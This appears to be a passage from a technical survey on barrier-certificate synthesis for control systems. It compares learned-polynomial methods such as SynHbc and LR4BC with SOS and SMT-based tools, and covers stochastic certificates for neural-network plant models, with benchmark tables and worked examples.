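*Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Continuous Systems* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2023) presented a first version of this method in a tool called SynNBC. The 2024 tool, SynHbc, extends it to hybrid systems, which switch between several equations of motion, as a walking robot does when a foot lands. Each mode has its own barrier function. At a switch from state x to state x′, the new function must satisfy B_new(x′) ≤ γB_old(x), where γ ≥ 0, so a state on the safe side stays there.

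SynHbc trains λ and γ along with the barrier functions, so the condition on Ḃ applies to every sample in the state space. This avoids the problem Peruffo and colleagues had, which was that samples almost never land on B = 0. The SOS check then discards the trained λ and γ and solves for new ones.

When a check fails, SynHbc looks for the state that violates the condition most, and for the nearest point to it where B = 0. It samples around the midpoint between them, keeps the samples that violate the condition, and fits the smallest ellipsoid around those. It then draws new training states from this ellipsoid.

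In one example with three state variables, the system starts inside the unit ball. Training used 500 samples from each of the three sets. With the sign convention used so far, the first candidate is about 1.7 at the initial state (−0.628, −0.613, −0.480), where it should be at most zero. After retraining with 100 states from the ellipsoid, the new candidate is about −2.3 there, and it passed the check. On a system with 13 variables, the total time was 37 seconds with samples from the ellipsoid, 149 seconds with samples from a ball around the worst state, and 80 seconds with a single counterexample per round.

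### Results on 36 systems

Zhao and colleagues compared five approaches, with a time limit of one hour per system. The table shows how many systems each approach found a certificate for.

| Tool | Method | Continuous (26) | Hybrid (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynHbc | Learned polynomial, SOS check | 24 | 10 |
| SynNBC | Learned polynomial, SOS check | 13 | 0 |
| FOSSIL | Neural network, dReal | 16 | 1 |
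| PENBMI | Joint search for B and λ | 11 | 5 |
| SOSTOOLS and YALMIP | Search for B with λ fixed | 15 | 2 |

SynNBC handles only continuous systems and FOSSIL only simple hybrid ones, so the continuous column is the fairer comparison. SynHbc leads there too. The two continuous systems it did not solve have three and four variables, and PENBMI solved them in 2 and 5 seconds.

The two algebraic searches together solved 22 of the 36 systems, and SynHbc solved the other 14. Of SynHbc's 34 certificates, 31 are quadratic and none has a degree above three, although the algebraic searches allowed degrees up to six. For those 14 systems, the algebraic searches therefore missed a suitable polynomial in the family they searched. Training helped by choosing a good B, not by providing a richer family of functions.

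SynHbc solved more systems, but it was slower than the search with λ fixed on all 17 that both could solve, averaging 14.1 seconds against 2.9. The search's times are the best from ten trials with different multipliers, however, so a user who had to run all ten might save no time.

Zhao and colleagues report that, on the 16 systems both tools solved, SynHbc took an average of 13 seconds and FOSSIL took 93. Two large systems account for nearly all of that difference. On the one with 13 variables, SynHbc took 37 seconds and FOSSIL took 149. On the one with 15, SynHbc took 80 seconds and FOSSIL took 1,257. On the other 14 systems, which have at most eight variables, FOSSIL was slightly faster, averaging 6.0 seconds compared with 6.4 for SynHbc.

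FOSSIL's results may also understate what a network with an SMT solver can do. FOSSIL ran out of time on one system with six variables, but in a separate test by the same researchers, a ReLU network checked by an SMT solver took 8 seconds.

The SOS check limits how much larger a system SynHbc can handle. For the largest system tested, with 23 variables, training took 9 seconds and the checks took 1,980. The condition on Ḃ has degree four for this system, so its Gram matrix has at least 300 rows. Training can also be the bottleneck. A linear system with 12 variables needed 12 rounds and 36 minutes, mostly to find counterexamples.

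### Repairing a failed candidate

A candidate that fails the check may need only a small correction. Chen, Lin and Ding (2025), in *A Learner-Refiner Framework for Barrier Certificate Generation*, use the SOS solver to make it. Their tool, LR4BC, trains a network whose units raise their input to a fixed power, then alternates between two convex problems:

1. Fix B and find the multipliers that give the largest margin ε in the conditions on Ḃ and on the unsafe states.
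2. Fix λ at the value just found, and search for a new B and new values of the other multipliers that make ε larger.

If the margin ε becomes positive, B is a certificate. The margin never falls from one step to the next, because the previous step's solution is still allowed, but it can stall below zero.

Suppose training on the one-variable system above returns B = x² − 0.9. This is negative at the unsafe state x = 0.9, so the first step can do no better than ε = −0.09, which λ = x² − 0.9 achieves. With that λ fixed, the second step can move to B = x² − ½, since

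−Ḃ + λB = 0.05 + (x² + 0.4)(1 − x²).

B is also at least 0.31 on the unsafe states, so ε is now 0.05 and the repair is complete. As printed, the method has no margin in the condition on the initial states, so step 1 would have no solution for a candidate that is positive at an initial state, like the first one in the SynHbc example.

Chen, Lin and Ding tested four systems, and LR4BC found a quadratic certificate for each with a single round of refinement. It took 0.84 seconds on average, compared with about 150 for FOSSIL 2.0. Most of that gap comes from one six-variable system, which took FOSSIL 591 seconds. Without that system, the averages are 0.85 seconds for LR4BC and 2.7 for FOSSIL. PRoTECT, which uses only SOS, needed polynomials of degree four or six for the first three systems and found no certificate for the fourth. These results show that combining learning with algebraic proof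 can be fast, but they give little evidence of how often repair fixes a bad candidate, because no system needed a second round.

A language model can also supply the candidate. Ren and Zhao (2026), in *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate*, proved 61% of 1,000 generated systems safe this way, compared with 36% for PENBMI and 59% for FOSSIL. They built every test system around a polynomial that never rises along trajectories. This favours a convex SOS search with λ = 0, which they did not include in the comparison.

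### Does the mixture beat both pure methods?

An independent test is less favourable to the mixture. In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) ran SynNBC, PRoTECT, FOSSIL and their own neural method on 13 benchmarks. Their method passes whole sets of states through the network during training, so a loss of zero is a proof. The table gives each tool's average time in seconds on the five benchmarks that all four could handle.

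| System | States | SynNBC | PRoTECT | FOSSIL | Set-based training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 4 | 11.6 | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.5 |
| Linear | 6 | 6.3 | 7.7 | 12.2 | 3.1 |
| Linear | 8 | 25.6 | 67.8 | 47.7 | 1.0 |
| Polynomial | 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Polynomial | 3 | 1.2 | 16.9 | 0.5 | 2.1 |

SynNBC was faster than PRoTECT on three of the five benchmarks and faster than FOSSIL on three, but on each of the five at least one pure method was faster than SynNBC. On these benchmarks SynNBC was more reliable than FOSSIL, which failed in three of ten runs on the linear system with six variables and in two of ten on the one with eight. SynNBC found no certificate for the other eight benchmarks. Five of those have non-polynomial equations, and the other three have several initial or unsafe sets or a curved unsafe region. FOSSIL solved seven of the eight in every run and the eighth in nine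 runs out of ten. Kranzlmüller and colleagues did not test the newer SynHbc, and they chose the network for their own method separately for each benchmark.

In these results, SynHbc solves more polynomial problems than either pure method, and its advantage over networks paired with SMT solvers is largest above about eight variables. It does not beat a simple SOS search when that search succeeds, and it cannot handle sines or exponentials unless someone first rewrites the equations. It also does not use the piecewise functions that let a small ReLU network fit a square region exactly.

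A method passes these tests by finding any valid certificate, so the results don't show which method verifies the larger region. None of the tested systems includes a neural network controller. If an engineer modelled a controller with 20 ReLU neurons exactly and added it to a plant with three state variables, the check would have 23 variables, as many as the largest system SynHbc solved.

### A neural plant with a polynomial certificate

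In *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions*, Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues (2022) use a neural network as the model of the system rather than as the certificate. The network f predicts the next state of the plant and controller together, with random noise v added, and the certificate is a polynomial from the start. The certificate gives a lower bound on the probability of staying safe, by the same argument as in the work of Mathiesen and colleagues.

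They divide the safe set into small regions. On each region, bound propagation gives linear functions l(x) and u(x) with l(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ u(x). The SOS program then forgets the network and treats its output as a free variable y that satisfies

(u(x) − y)(y − l(x)) ≥ 0

in every coordinate. This is like the sector inequality for a neuron, but it covers the whole network at once. A plant with two state variables therefore needs four variables in the SOS program, two for x and two for y, whether the network has 64 neurons or 320.

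Suppose the bounds show that |y| ≤ ½|x| for a system with one state variable, and let the certificate be B = x². If the noise has variance σ², the expected value of B after one step is y² + σ², which is at most x² + σ², so B rises by at most σ² per step on average. If σ = 0.05, the system starts at zero and states beyond ±1 are unsafe, then the system stays safe for ten steps with probability at least 1 − 10 × 0.0025, or 97.5%.

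The looseness of the linear bounds limits the method. For a pendulum model with one layer of 64 neurons, linear bounds on 120 regions gave a guarantee of 99.5%, whereas constant bounds on each region gave only 46.8%. With 480 regions, the guarantee fell from 99.5% for one layer to 91.9% for two, 78.8% for three and 12.4% for five. All four networks imitate the same controlled pendulum, so looser bounds probably explain most of the decline.

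More regions tighten the bounds, but each region adds constraints to the SOS program. On a cart-pole model with four state variables, going from 960 regions to 3,840 raised the guarantee from 37.5% to 59.9% and the computing time from 18 minutes to almost four hours. For a robot model with five state variables, the guarantee remained 0% even with 1,728 regions. Mazouz and colleagues identify this division into regions as the method's bottleneck.

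When the guarantee is below 95%, a linear program computes a correction to add to the input in the regions where B may rise too much. The correction moves the next state as close as possible to the minimum of B. With the linear bounds, this raised the guarantee to at least 95% in all but two of the cases that needed correction.

The percentages may cover only one time step. The guarantee for N steps is 1 − η − βN, where η limits B on the initial states and β limits its expected rise per step. In the first row of the results, β is 0.531 and the guarantee is 0.468, so N must be 1 unless the printed values of β already include the factor N. If N is 1, the two-layer pendulum's guarantee would fall from 91.9% to about 21% over ten steps with the same certificate.

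Mazouz and colleagues trained the pendulum and cart-pole models on 5,000 to 50,000 data points. As with any fitted model, the guarantee holds for the real machine only if the assumed noise covers the model's errors.
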